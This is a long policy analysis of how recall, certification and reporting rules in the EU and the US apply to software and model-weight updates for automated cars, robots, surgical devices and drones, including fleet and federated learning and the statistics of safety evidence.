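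Waymo has argued that recall procedures do not reflect the continuous improvement of automated driving software and should consider how quickly a company can fix a whole fleet. NHTSA maintains that a remedy must be shown to eliminate the risk. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reports both positions but names no spokesperson for either. The article is unreliable on the timing of Austin's violations, placing all 19 after the update, while the district's own letter places only five after 5 November.

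Waymo's view has some merit. The school bus recall came after the repair and changed nothing in the cars, and headlines about thousands of recalled robotaxis can make a company that reports its faults look worse than one that quietly corrects them. A recall also doesn't reflect the accidents that the cars avoid. Rivers mentions Waymo's claim that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that is right, a rule that slowed improvements in general could lead to more deaths.

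But the law requires a report only for safety defects, not for every improvement. Without the school bus report, outsiders would probably not have learned that a routine release in August had caused the cars to pass stopped school buses. A good average safety record also does not answer a complaint about a specific danger. A human driver with a spotless record still has to stop for a school bus, and cannot excuse passing one by showing how often other people do it. NHTSA's demand is therefore reasonable, though the 20 quiet weeks in the calculation above suggest it may be hard to meet. If recall law needs reform, requiring this kind of evidence before a maker lifts a restriction would be a useful change.

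The vehicle rule could also be improved by starting the reporting deadline when a maker begins installing a patch, as FDA's rule on corrections and removals does. Under 21 CFR Part 806, a medical device maker must report to FDA within ten working days of starting a correction or removal meant to reduce a risk to health. A correction includes modifying a device where it stands, so a software patch counts. The vehicle rule's five days run from the maker's decision that a safety defect exists, an internal judgment that is harder to date than the start of an installation. Had FDA's rule applied to Waymo's school bus fix, which began on 5 November, the report would have been due around 20 November, before the safety board met.

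FDA also addresses the worry about continuous improvement by distinguishing a recall from an enhancement, which is a change that improves a device that did not violate the law. If a maker corrects a device but does not have to report it, it must still keep a record of the correction and its reasons. FDA classifies recalls by the seriousness of the danger and monitors whether they are effective. However, the fix may need a new 510(k), so it can take longer to reach patients than Waymo's fix took to reach its cars.

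### What a recall needs, and what a learning robot may lack

Before a recall, somebody has to recognize the defect. This was fairly easy with the school buses, because Texas law specifies what every driver must do and the buses carry cameras that record violations. A home robot that occasionally hands someone a knife blade-first breaks no traffic law, and probably nobody films it. Its maker might have to piece the pattern together from a few complaints that each describe a slightly different problem. Waymo's engineers could also trace the school bus fault to the August release, but a fault in a robot that learns a little every day may not come from any particular release.

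The maker must also know which machines have the defect. Waymo owns its cars and knows what software each one runs, so it could report 3,067 cars where NHTSA had estimated 2,000. A company that sells robots will lose track of some of them when owners resell them or disconnect them from the internet. The problem is worse when each robot learns on its own. Suppose a company has sold 10,000 identical robots, and 40 have taught themselves to reach across a lit stove. NHTSA's recall form asks for the estimated percentage of vehicles with the defect. Waymo entered 100% in its school bus, flood and June freeway recalls. The robot maker would enter 0.4%, and its sales records would not show which 40 robots had the defect.

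Finally, the remedy must be testable, and the repaired machine must stay as it was when it passed the test. A robot that keeps learning could pick up the same habit again, particularly if reaching across the stove is the quickest way to finish a task and its training rewards speed. The maker could freeze the relevant skill after the repair, or put a limit on the arm that learning cannot change. It could also ban the activity temporarily, as Waymo did with freeways. That works well for cars because a map shows where the freeways are. A robot that has to stay away from toddlers must first recognize them, so the ban will fail if the defect is in its recognition.

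## Which update rules reach robots and drones

Most robots are sold without any authority having examined them, so there is usually no approval to check an update against. A European carmaker must check whether new braking software still fits the car's type approval, but the maker of a warehouse humanoid typically has only its own declaration that the robot is safe. The rules that do bind robot and drone makers after sale come from separate laws on machinery, AI, cybersecurity, aviation, consumer products and workplaces. A new set of model weights can fall under several of these laws or almost none.

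### Planned changes under the EU Machinery Regulation

The most detailed of these laws is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), or Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It covers most products with powered moving parts, from band saws to humanoid robots. Makers of most of these products assess the designs themselves, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark. Robots that reached the market before 20 January 2027 only have to meet the old directive.

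The Regulation requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". A physical or digital change to a machine already on the market counts as one only if it meets all of these conditions:

- the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it;
- it affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk;
- it makes new protection necessary, either guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

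Read literally, the definition of a substantial modification would never cover a maker's own updates, because a maker can hardly release an update without planning it. It would cover only changes made by others, such as a warehouse operator who retrains its robots to lift heavier crates. The preamble to the European Union's regulation suggests a narrower exemption for planned updates, because it expects the maker's risk assessment to address updates foreseen when the machine goes on sale. On that reading, an update that nobody had foreseen by then could still be a substantial modification.

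Even on the narrower reading, the Regulation does not specify how precisely a maker must foresee an update. The FDA, by contrast, expects a change control plan to give tests and passing criteria for each change. A robot maker might argue that one sentence in its risk assessment about "periodic improvements to object handling" is enough, and for most robots nobody outside the company reads that assessment before sale.

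The condition about new protection excludes further cases. Suppose an update teaches a humanoid to carry 15 kg crates above shoulder height, and the warehouse now needs a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the robot when someone walks through. If the curtain requires changes to the robot's safety controls, the update meets the condition. But if the update makes the robot swing its elbow out at head height, and the sensible fix is to retrain the model, the change is not substantial, however dangerous it is, because no new guard is needed.

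Whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties, except for private owners who modify a machine for their own use. The threshold is lower for importers and distributors, who are treated as the manufacturer if they modify a product in a way that "might" affect its compliance. A dealer who installs its own AI model on imported humanoids could easily meet that threshold. But for a robot outside the listed high-risk categories, the new assessment is again a self-assessment, and no authority has to see the result.

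A different duty protects people after a bad update is released. If a maker has reason to believe its machines no longer conform, it must immediately correct, withdraw or recall them. If the machines endanger people, it must also inform the national authorities. This duty covers both planned and unplanned changes, but it depends on the maker noticing the problem.

### Safety functions that learn

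The Regulation is stricter about learned software that protects people. A maker needs a notified body for any safety component or built-in system that has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and ensures safety functions. The Machinery Expert Group (2026), which brings together the Commission, national authorities and interested organizations, confirms in draft minutes that following a standard does not exempt makers of these products from this requirement.

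Under one of the permitted procedures, the notified body examines a specimen and issues a certificate valid for up to five years. The maker must report every later modification that may affect conformity, and each one requires an addition to the certificate. Unlike the definition of substantial modification, this requirement has no exception for planned changes. Strictly, it applies to the approved type, meaning the design of robots still to be built. But a maker that sends the same weights to new and old robots would in practice need the notified body's agreement.

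The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear which safety functions need a notified body. The term might cover any safety function trained with machine learning, including one with frozen weights, or only one that keeps learning in use. The second reading better fits the word's ordinary meaning. But it would let a maker avoid the notified body by freezing a person detector and retraining it in the office every month, even though the detector in the warehouse would change as much as one that learns in use.

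The official guide to the Regulation may settle this. IBF Solutions, a machinery compliance consultancy, reports that the first draft chapters appeared on 19 October 2026, three months before the rules take effect. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which opposes any delay, says several industry associations had asked for the notified-body requirement to wait until at least 24 months after the guide resolves the question. The associations have a point, since a company cannot book an assessment if it does not know whether it needs one, but their proposed delay would leave the least familiar safety systems to self-assessment.

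Other provisions limit the changes that a machine or its operators may make. The maker's risk assessment must set the limits of each safety function. Neither the machine nor its operators may alter settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, including during the learning phase. A self-evolving machine must not act beyond its "defined task and movement space", and it must always be possible to correct the machine to keep it safe. A movement space is easy to define for a robot in a marked-out aisle, but a defined task means much less for a humanoid that its maker sells as able to do anything. These limits do not cover updates that the maker itself releases.

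### Version records and access to weights

From January, new machinery must be able to identify the software it needs to operate safely and make this information easy to access at any time. It must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software or configuration. A log of the safety software versions uploaded after sale must remain available for five years after each upload. If a maker released safety software every two weeks, the log would hold about 130 versions at a time.

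Makers of self-evolving machines must also enable recording of how software-based safety systems reach their decisions, and the data must be kept for one year. An investigator who starts work 14 months after an accident could find out which version was running but might have no record of what it decided. Both sets of records serve only to show conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request for them. These provisions give an injured worker no right to the records.

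An authority may also demand the source code or programming logic of safety software if it needs this to check compliance. The Regulation defines source code as software written in a programming language that humans can understand, so a neural network's weights don't qualify. For autonomous machines whose safety depends on sensor data, the technical file must describe the system's capabilities and limitations, its data, and how the maker developed, tested and validated it. An inspector will probably find this description more useful than the weights.

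Makers have objected to the timing. CECIMO, the European association of machine tool makers, pointed out in *Simplification Priorities for the Digital Omnibus* (2025) that standards for these requirements were unlikely to appear before late 2026. In CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), several associations asked the Commission to postpone the software protections and the version log until the Cyber Resilience Act takes full effect. The Machinery Regulation amendments that followed in July 2026 did not include that postponement.

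### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to risk. AI in a product is high-risk if it is a safety component or the product itself, and if the law covering that product requires an outside body to assess the product. Under the Act's own definition, a substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Because the definition refers to the initial assessment, a change planned only after that assessment does not count as foreseen.

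Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after any substantial modification, even if the system stays with the same user. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes to it and its performance are not substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. This resembles FDA's predetermined change control plan, but the Act gives much less detail on how narrow the changes must be or how the provider must test them.

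Article 43(4) will no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved machinery to a list of products that the AI Act leaves mostly to their own sector's law. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardization, describes this amendment as a late proposal that long remained contentious. The Omnibus also postponed the rules for high-risk AI in products by a year, to 2 August 2028, and those for other high-risk uses to 2 December 2027. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline since updated, therefore lists 2028 as the year the Act is due to take full effect.

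The Commission must write rules for high-risk AI under the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. Article 43 is not among the articles they must reflect. Some of its substance may still apply, because the Act's quality management article requires procedures for managing modifications, and its rules on technical documentation require a description of predetermined changes. Machinery makers might therefore have to document their planned changes in detail, while the Machinery Regulation's looser definition would still determine whether they needed a new assessment.

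Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, argue that workers face a two-year limbo. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognize a colleague and does not brake, with no record that would show the driver or a safety representative why. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, by the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP, notes that the existing safety requirements still apply in full in the meantime. From January 2027, if the forklift's braking system counts as self-evolving, those requirements include keeping records of its decisions for a year. The complaint is still partly right, because the requirements do not give the driver access to those records.

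The new rules will miss many updates to robots. They cover only AI that the Act classifies as high-risk, and under the Omnibus, a system meant solely for automation, convenience or better performance, such as a model that moves crates, does not fulfill a safety function. A model that swings a heavy arm could still count as a safety component, because the amended definition also includes parts whose failure endangers people. But the high-risk classification also depends on the product law requiring an outside assessment, which a humanoid without a learned safety function does not need.

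Medical devices stay under the AI Act's full regime, so Article 43(4) will apply to many surgical robots from August 2028. Systems of a type already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. This gives manufacturers a reason to avoid substantial improvements to old models, which could oblige them to meet all the Act's high-risk requirements at once.

### Security updates under the Cyber Resilience Act

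The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, which include most robots that connect to a network. It excludes medical devices, type-approved vehicles and products certified under EU aviation law. From 11 December 2027, makers must be able to fix vulnerabilities through security updates, generally for at least five years. Where appropriate, these updates must install automatically unless the owner opts out.

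Makers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting and severe security incidents, starting with an early warning within 24 hours. According to the European Commission, this duty begins on 11 September 2026. If a robot breaks someone's wrist because of badly trained weights and no attacker was involved, this Act does not require the maker to report it.

Where technically feasible, the Act requires makers to provide security updates separately from updates to functions. A warehouse that distrusts a new model for its robot arms could then install an urgent security patch without accepting the new weights. However, the Act does not require the maker to keep supporting the old weights. A new model may also require a new cybersecurity assessment if it changes the robot's intended purpose or affects compliance with the security requirements.

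### Drones

In both the EU and the United States, the obligations depend more on how someone flies a drone than on what its software does.

Small drones for low-risk flights in the EU carry a class mark under Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945, which sets requirements such as maximum weight and speed. The maker must take software changes into account so that the drones it produces keep meeting these requirements. If a notified body certified the design, the maker must also tell that body about modifications that may affect conformity. The regulation allowed DJI to remove its European take-off blocks because, for the classes concerned, it requires a function that warns the pilot about restricted airspace but doesn't require one that prevents take-off.

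Delivery drones usually fly beyond the pilot's sight, which puts them in the EU's "specific" category. The operator needs an authorization from the national aviation authority, based on a risk assessment of the planned flights, and must apply to amend it if the operation or its safety measures change significantly. For riskier operations, the EU Aviation Safety Agency also examines the drone's design. Once a drone has a type certificate, the agency must approve major design changes, while an approved design organization can approve minor ones. An operator that does not control the software therefore needs the maker to explain each update to know whether its authorization still covers the operation.

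The Omnibus extends AI requirements to aviation more weakly than to machinery. The Commission must take the AI Act's technical requirements "into account" when it adopts certain aviation rules, but it has no deadline to do so. The Machinery Regulation largely excludes aircraft, but not machinery mounted on them, so a parcel winch under a drone might need its own declaration of conformity.

In the United States, most commercial drones under 55 pounds fly under part 107 of the federal aviation regulations, without an airworthiness certificate. The pilot must check before each flight that the drone is in a safe condition, but the maker can send out new flight software without asking the Federal Aviation Administration. Among other limits, the drone must still broadcast its identity, and the maker declares to the agency that the drone does so.

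Part 107 does not ordinarily allow a company to deliver parcels by drone beyond the pilot's sight. The company may instead fly under an exemption or a waiver whose conditions refer to a particular aircraft and its procedures, and it needs the FAA's agreement for any update that conflicts with those conditions. Some delivery drones also have a type certificate, as Matternet's M2 has since 2022. The FAA must then approve any major change, and a change is minor only if it has no appreciable effect on reliability, operational characteristics or other qualities that affect airworthiness. The airworthiness criteria for such drones require the maker to test all software that may affect safe operation, control every version throughout the drone's life, and record defects and modifications. No comparable federal rule exists for robots that walk around warehouses.

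In August 2025 the agency proposed part 108, a framework for routine flights beyond visual line of sight. A maker would declare that its aircraft meets industry standards the agency has accepted, instead of obtaining a type certificate. As with self-certified cars, the maker would be the first to judge whether new flight software still matched its declaration. Unlike with cars, the operator would also need a permit or certificate from the same agency, and the agency could restrict flights without first proving a defect.

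### American homes and workplaces

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has authority over most household products in the United States, which would normally include home robots. The CPSC does not approve products or software before release. A maker must report to the agency immediately (within 24 hours, under the regulations) once the maker has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a defect could create a substantial product hazard, or that the product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. If the maker is unsure, it generally has ten working days to investigate. After a hearing, the CPSC can order the company to repair or replace the product or refund the price.

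The 24-hour period starts only when the information points to a hazard, and the maker is not required to look for that information after an update.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates employers, not the companies that make their equipment. It has no specific standard for robots and relies on general rules, including employers' duty to keep a workplace free of recognized hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. Employers must report a work-related death within eight hours, and a work-related amputation, loss of an eye or hospital admission within 24 hours.

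The duty to prevent harm therefore falls on a warehouse that may not know its robots received new weights overnight. A hazard is also hard to call "recognized" on the first morning after an update introduced it. OSHA can fine the warehouse and require it to remove the hazard, which might mean switching the robots off, but it cannot order the robot maker to recall the same model from every other customer. The CPSC's power to order recalls covers consumer products, not warehouse humanoids. No federal agency has a general power over industrial robots like NHTSA's power over cars.

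### What robot safety standards ask for

Standards fill part of this gap. In the United States they are voluntary unless a contract or rule makes them binding. In the EU, a maker that follows an officially recognized standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that standard covers.

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, whose two parts cover the robot and the complete installation. Its 2011 edition required makers to tell users which tests to run after hardware or software changes that can affect safety functions, and the 2025 revision added cybersecurity requirements. ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, and UL 3300 covers service and entertainment robots, including those in homes.

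These standards suit an installation that an engineer assembles, tests and hands over. Someone who replaces a gripper can stop the line and repeat the checks. When a software update arrives overnight, no one is clearly responsible for repeating them, particularly if the maker thinks the model affects only performance and treats the safety controller as a separate system that has not changed.

That separation is harder to maintain in humanoids. An ordinary industrial arm becomes safe when its safety controller cuts the power, but a two-legged robot without power falls over, possibly onto someone. Standards experts have therefore begun work on ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. In a robot like Figure's, where a neural network keeps the balance, new weights could change how the robot stops even if the emergency button and its wiring are unchanged.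 A useful standard would require the maker to repeat the stopping tests after every change to that network, with the robot carrying a load and on a slippery floor.

### One new model in four machines

Suppose that in the summer of 2027 a company has trained a new manipulation model, which controls how a machine grasps, moves and releases objects. Compared with the old model, it completes 97% of test tasks instead of 94%, moves 20% faster, and reaches around obstacles instead of waiting. The company adapts it for a warehouse humanoid, a home robot, a surgical robot and a delivery drone that lowers parcels on a winch. The update consists only of weights.

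The humanoid has a separate controller that limits speed and force and stops the arms when a sensor detects a person. The new model performs no safety function, and the maker foresaw this kind of update in its risk assessment. Under the Machinery Regulation, the maker can therefore release the weights without outside approval, though it should check that its risk assessment still holds for an arm that reaches around things. If the same network also decided when to stop for people, the maker would have to determine whether that function was self-evolving, and might need a notified body. In the United States, the maker needs no federal permission in either case.

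It is unclear whether the EU's Machinery Regulation applies to the home robot. The regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the laws on low-voltage or radio equipment. A washing machine with Wi-Fi is clearly excluded, but it is less clear that a humanoid that folds laundry counts as a household appliance. The answer makes little difference for this update, since the maker will generally do its own assessment of the product either way. However, the robot must keep the five-year version log required by the Machinery Regulation only if the exclusion does not apply.

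In the surgical robot, the model holds tissue aside while the surgeon operates. Faster movement could injure the patient, and handling tissue is part of the device's purpose, so the outcome is much the same as for the retrained person detector. The manufacturer would probably need a new 510(k) in the United States. In the EU, it would need the notified body's approval or, for a device in a middle risk class, would have to do whatever its contract with that body requires.

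The drone's operator has to consider which assumptions about people on the ground its authorization is based on. Suppose the old model released a parcel only when the area below was clear, and the new one will deliver beside an obstacle that might be a child. That update changes a safety measure, so an EU operator should return to the aviation authority. An American operator would check the terms of its exemption or, if the drone has a type certificate, ask the manufacturer whether the change is major.

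| Machine | Who must agree before release in the EU | Who must agree before release in the US | Whom to tell if the model proves dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse humanoid | Nobody, unless the model performs a learned safety function | Nobody | EU: the maker tells national authorities. US: the employer reports serious injuries to OSHA |
| Home robot | Usually nobody | Nobody | EU: the maker tells national authorities. US: the maker tells the CPSC |
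| Surgical robot | The notified body, depending on risk class and contract | FDA, unless an authorized plan covers the change | EU: the maker tells national authorities. US: the maker tells FDA |
| Delivery drone | The aviation authority, if the change affects the authorization or a certified design | The Federal Aviation Administration, if the change is major or conflicts with the terms of an exemption | The aviation authority, through accident and defect reports |

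The amount of outside review does not closely match the danger. A trained surgical team watches every movement of the surgical robot, and a regulator will probably still examine its new weights. The home robot can receive the same weights without any review, though it works among children and visitors who know nothing about it, often with nobody watching.

### Is existing product law enough?

Perlo and colleagues argue in *Embodied AI* that existing policies on industrial robots and automated vehicles do not cover the full range of risks from these machines, and they recommend mandatory testing and certification. The opposing view is that product law already prohibits dangerous machines, whatever the source of the danger. EU lawmakers relied on a version of this argument when they moved machinery out of most of the AI Act to avoid overlapping rules. CECIMO goes further, complaining that makers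 will have to meet the Machinery Regulation's cybersecurity requirements and then adapt again for the Cyber Resilience Act.

As defenders of product law argue, the EU's existing rules already contain much of what a new statute on embodied AI would require. A humanoid robot that hits people fails the Machinery Regulation's safety requirements, whether the cause is a loose bolt or faulty model weights, and the maker has to correct it. The Regulation also addresses machines that learn.

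Perlo and colleagues have the stronger argument on timing. For humanoids and home robots, the law mostly applies after someone discovers a fault, and by then an overnight update may have reached thousands of machines. The gap is even wider in American workplaces, because the agency that investigates an injury has no power over the company that sent the update. Certification usually means certification at first sale, which would not close either gap unless it also covered later versions.

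Mandatory certification of every update would cost a great deal and would delay repairs as well as new features. A more modest reform would make robot makers file with an authority, before release, each change to the weights that control movement, much as Chinese carmakers file their upgrades. It would require prior review only for changes to learned safety functions. The EU could also count an update as "foreseen" under the Machinery Regulation only if the maker described it, and the tests it must pass, at first sale. The regulation's exception for planned changes would then work much more like an FDA plan. The Commission could make those descriptions mandatory in its new AI requirements for machinery, due by August 2028, but the European Parliament and the member states would have to amend the regulation to change the definition itself.

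## Learning from a whole fleet

Requiring makers to file new weights before release would suit a company that retrains its robots every few months, but fleet learning can produce new weights several times in an afternoon. The control an authority could keep depends mainly on how many versions the learning produces and how long each one stays in service.

### The learning loop

The learning loop starts with a recording of each attempt at a task. In the 96-robot trial described in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, robots packed a phone and its accessories into a box, and each attempt produced about 1.58 GB of data, mostly camera images. An operator marked the attempt as a success or a failure and reset the table. The complete record then went to the training servers.

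The algorithm then selected what the policy would learn from. After a failed attempt, it took up to three seconds of the recording from just before the end and searched the successful attempts for moments with similar camera images and joint positions. It trained the policy more often on the closest matches, typically ten, and never trained it to imitate a failed movement. In a smaller run with 16 robots, the success rate was 86.7% with this selection and 64.2% without it.

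Retraining and redeployment can follow a recording within minutes. In the system that Wang and colleagues tested on 16 robots, a recording typically reached the central learner in 41 seconds, and a new policy reached the robots in 38 seconds. The learner sent out a new policy after every 50 training steps, and each robot loaded it between tasks.

A commercial maker would need two more steps before customers' robots ran the new weights. In validation, it tests the new version on robots and situations not used in training. In a staged release, it sends the version to a few machines, watches them, and extends the release only if nothing goes wrong. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes a similar sequence for robotaxis, with a readiness review before release and monitoring against the same measures afterward. The two research loops, as their developers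 describe them, have no safety test between retraining and redeployment. People supervised the robots instead, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explicitly model safety.

Performance improved substantially. Success at packing phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3% after a day in which the 96 robots made 9,834 attempts. People operating the robots by remote control succeeded 75% of the time. The developers sensibly measured the final rate on two robots that had contributed no training data, but with two failures in 120 trials, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 94%. In Wang and colleagues' trial, a policy trained only on human demonstrations scored 0.76 on average. Training on stored recordings of successes and failures raised the score to 0.88, and about 60 robot-hours of live fleet learning raised it to 0.95. For the four longer tasks, these scores include credit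 for partly completed work.

Larger fleets learn faster. *SOP* (2026) reports that the time needed to reach 80% success fell roughly in proportion to the number of robots as the fleet grew from one to four. But retraining can make a policy worse. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, performance on two of the tasks fell below its starting level when only eight robots supplied the data.

Both systems learned from whether the robot completed its task. If a robot brushed past someone's hand and still packed the phone, an operator who judged only the packing would mark the attempt a success, and training could then spread that movement to the whole fleet.

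### Averaging models instead of pooling recordings

Robots in homes and hospitals record things that people may not want to upload. In federated learning, the recordings stay where they are. A server sends the current weights to every site, each site trains its copy on its own recordings, and the sites send back only the changes to the weights. The server averages these changes, giving more influence to sites with more data:

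*θ*ᵣ = *θ*ᵣ₋₁ + Σₖ (*n*ₖ / *n*) × Δₖ

Here *θ*ᵣ denotes the shared weights after round *r*, Δₖ the change from site *k*, *n*ₖ the number of training samples at that site and *n* the total across all sites. Suppose one weight is 0.40. A site with 300 samples raises it by 0.10, and a site with 100 samples lowers it by 0.10. The new value is 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.10 − 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.45. Neither site has run a robot with that value, so tests at the sites before averaging cannot show how the averaged network behaves.

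*An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Duan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared federated training with ordinary training on pooled data. In simulation, the best model did about equally well with either method, succeeding 97.5% of the time with federated training and 97.0% with pooled. On real robot arms stacking cubes, federated training did much worse, with 55.0% success against 70.8% for pooled training with two sites, and 43.3% against 67.8% with three.

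The likely cause is that the real sites differed in ways the simulated ones did not. All the arms were the same model, but calibration and operators' habits varied so much that the commands for one wrist joint were about 100 degrees apart at two of the sites. The averaged policy usually reached for the right cube but often could not stack it precisely or grip it firmly, and a poor grip is a safety problem if the robot is carrying a pan.

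### Where an authority can act

Central retraining fits existing rules best if the maker collects data, trains a new version and then releases it on a known date. In *Current status on the interplay of AI, vehicle safety and responsible AI*, Abate presents the carmakers' view of this process. Vehicles report findings to the maker, which either discards them or develops an update. Software written by machine learning goes through the same checks as any other software, including the check on whether it needs a new RXSWIN. Wang and colleagues' system also numbers each snapshot of its training data, so a maker could record which data produced each release.

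Continuous learning has no such natural pause. An authority could hardly review a new version every 50 training steps, so it would have to set rules for which versions the server may release. In the 96-robot trial, the policy ran on cloud servers, so inspecting the robots' own software would not have revealed a new version. However, each command sent to a robot carried the number of the policy version that produced it, and a regulator could require the same of commercial fleets.

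Federated learning allows a similar control. The sites need the latest average to continue training, but their robots don't have to act on it. A maker could let the training copy change every hour while the robots ran an older version that had passed its tests. An inspector at the server could test each average, but not the recordings used to produce it. Training and use are harder to separate in the two fleet trials, because robots must act on the new policy to produce the next round of data. A maker could confine that step to robots at its own test sites, but would lose much of the variety that makes customers' data valuable.

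Adaptation to each site is the hardest case. Duan and colleagues also tried sharing only part of the network and letting each site keep its own version of the rest. This raised the weakest of their three models from 75.25% to 85.75%. But the server held only the shared part, which scored zero when they tested it alone. An authority would therefore have to examine each site's version separately. Physical Intelligence, a US robotics company, describes going further by improving a single step of a skill, such as aligning a screwdriver, with hours or even minutes of data, ideally on board the robot. Each robot could then have its own version.

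### How much evidence one version can gather

The formula used for Austin's school bus violations also shows how many hours *T* without a serious failure a robot fleet needs to show, with 95% confidence, that such failures are rarer than one in 100,000 hours. Setting *e*^(−*T*/100,000) to 5% gives

*T* = 100,000 × ln 20 ≈ 300,000 hours

A fleet of 1,000 robots working 10 hours a day needs 30 days to reach that total. One serious failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 474,000 hours, or 47 days.

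*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that confidence of this kind means robots worse than the target would have had at most a 5% chance of getting through the test without a failure. It does not mean a 95% probability that the robots are safe. The calculation assumes that neither the machine nor its surroundings change. Zhao and colleagues treat a thoroughly retrained component as having a new, unknown failure rate.

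With weekly releases, the fleet runs each version for only 70,000 hours. Even a week without a serious failure would show only that such failures happen less than about once in 23,000 hours. The maker could go years without a serious failure and never show that any one version met the target.

A contributor to the thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, on a system safety mailing list, defends such calculations as a best case, because a claim that fails even on the assumption that nothing changed was overoptimistic. Many claims about cars fail this way. Kalra and Paddock found in *Driving to Safety* that showing the reliability of automated vehicles would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, so test driving alone could not provide the evidence before sale.

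Separate versions make the problem much worse. If the 1,000 robots work at 50 sites and each site has its own version, only 20 robots can supply evidence for each version, and gathering enough takes them about four years. A robot with its own version would need 82 years.

### What a staged release can catch

A staged release limits how many people are near machines running a bad version while the maker learns about it. The table shows a plausible schedule for the same fleet and what the maker could claim after each stage if no serious failure had occurred.

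| Stage | Robots | Days | Total hours so far | Serious failures are rarer than (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 10 | 2 | 200 | One in 67 hours |
| Tenth of the fleet | 100 | 5 | 5,200 | One in 1,700 hours |
| Whole fleet | 1,000 | 30 | 305,200 | One in 100,000 hours |

Suppose a new version has a fault that seriously hurts someone once in 500 hours. If every robot received it at once, the fault would cause about 20 injuries on the first day. In the pilot it would cause one every five days, and in the second stage two a day, so it would almost certainly be discovered before the release reached the other 900 robots. A fault that hurts someone once in 50,000 hours has only about a 10% chance of doing so in the first two stages. If it didn't, the release would go to the whole fleet, and the fault would hurt someone about every five days.

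Safety researchers have tried to turn this practice into a method. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company bases each stage of deployment on a cautious prediction from safe operation so far. According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), Bishop and colleagues consider the practice inevitable. Koopman and Wagner, in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), likewise argue that releasing a car despite uncertainty about its safety may be tolerable if its expected safety is acceptable and feedback from use quickly reduces the uncertainty.

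That is a reasonable way to introduce a new machine, since the maker has to get evidence somehow. It works less well for a machine that changes every week, because much of what the maker learns concerns a version it has already replaced. The feedback still helps if it reveals faults that the maker then fixes. But a week without reported problems provides little reassurance about the next week's version unless there is a good reason to think the evidence still applies.

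### What could replace some of the hours

Simulation is the cheapest substitute. Ten thousand simulated robots running at normal speed would complete 300,000 hours in 30 hours. The results are only as good as the simulator, though. In an unusually direct check, Duan and colleagues built a simulated copy of one of their sites and ran the models from the three-site experiment in it. The simulator correctly ranked pooled training above federated training, but the success rates were 13.6% and 7.8% in simulation, compared with 67.8% and 43.3% on the real arms. The cube positions were not identical in the two sets of trials, but the gap is still far too large for a maker to estimate a real failure rate from the simulator. Simulation may therefore help a maker choose between two versions without showing how often either will hurt someone.

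In shadow running, the new version receives a working robot's sensor data and calculates commands, while the old version stays in control. The whole fleet could compare the two for 10,000 hours a day without exposing anyone to the new version's mistakes. This works well for finding moments when the new version would have braked later or pressed harder. But it relies on the danger being visible when the two versions first disagree, because the recording cannot show what would have happened if the robot had followed the new version's commands.

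A maker might also count some of the old version's record toward the new one. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much credit is justified when an assessor is 90% confident that conditions after a change are no worse than before. In the paper's example, an automated car has driven without failure in winter and will now drive in summer. About 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and each additional winter scenario adds less credit than the one before.

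If the same ratio applied to the robot fleet, 300,000 clean hours with the old version would reduce the hours needed with the new one by 36,000, or less than four of the 30 days. Even that may be too optimistic, because the car's software stayed the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. Their method also needs independent grounds for believing that the change did no harm. Weather statistics can provide those grounds for a change of season, but a maker that has retrained a robot's weights is still trying to establish that the retraining did no harm.

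The most promising way to reduce the new evidence each version needs is to rely on protections that learning cannot change. Zhao and colleagues suggest that if a simple safety system, such as one that stops a vehicle, prevents most accidents, the overall failure rate may stay roughly constant while the learned part changes. A robot maker could then reuse much more evidence from earlier versions. The researchers call this only a first approximation, because a retrained network makes different mistakes and the safety system may be worse at catching them. For example, a force limit that has worked for years on a robot that grips too hard will not help if the next version drops things.

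### One fault in every machine

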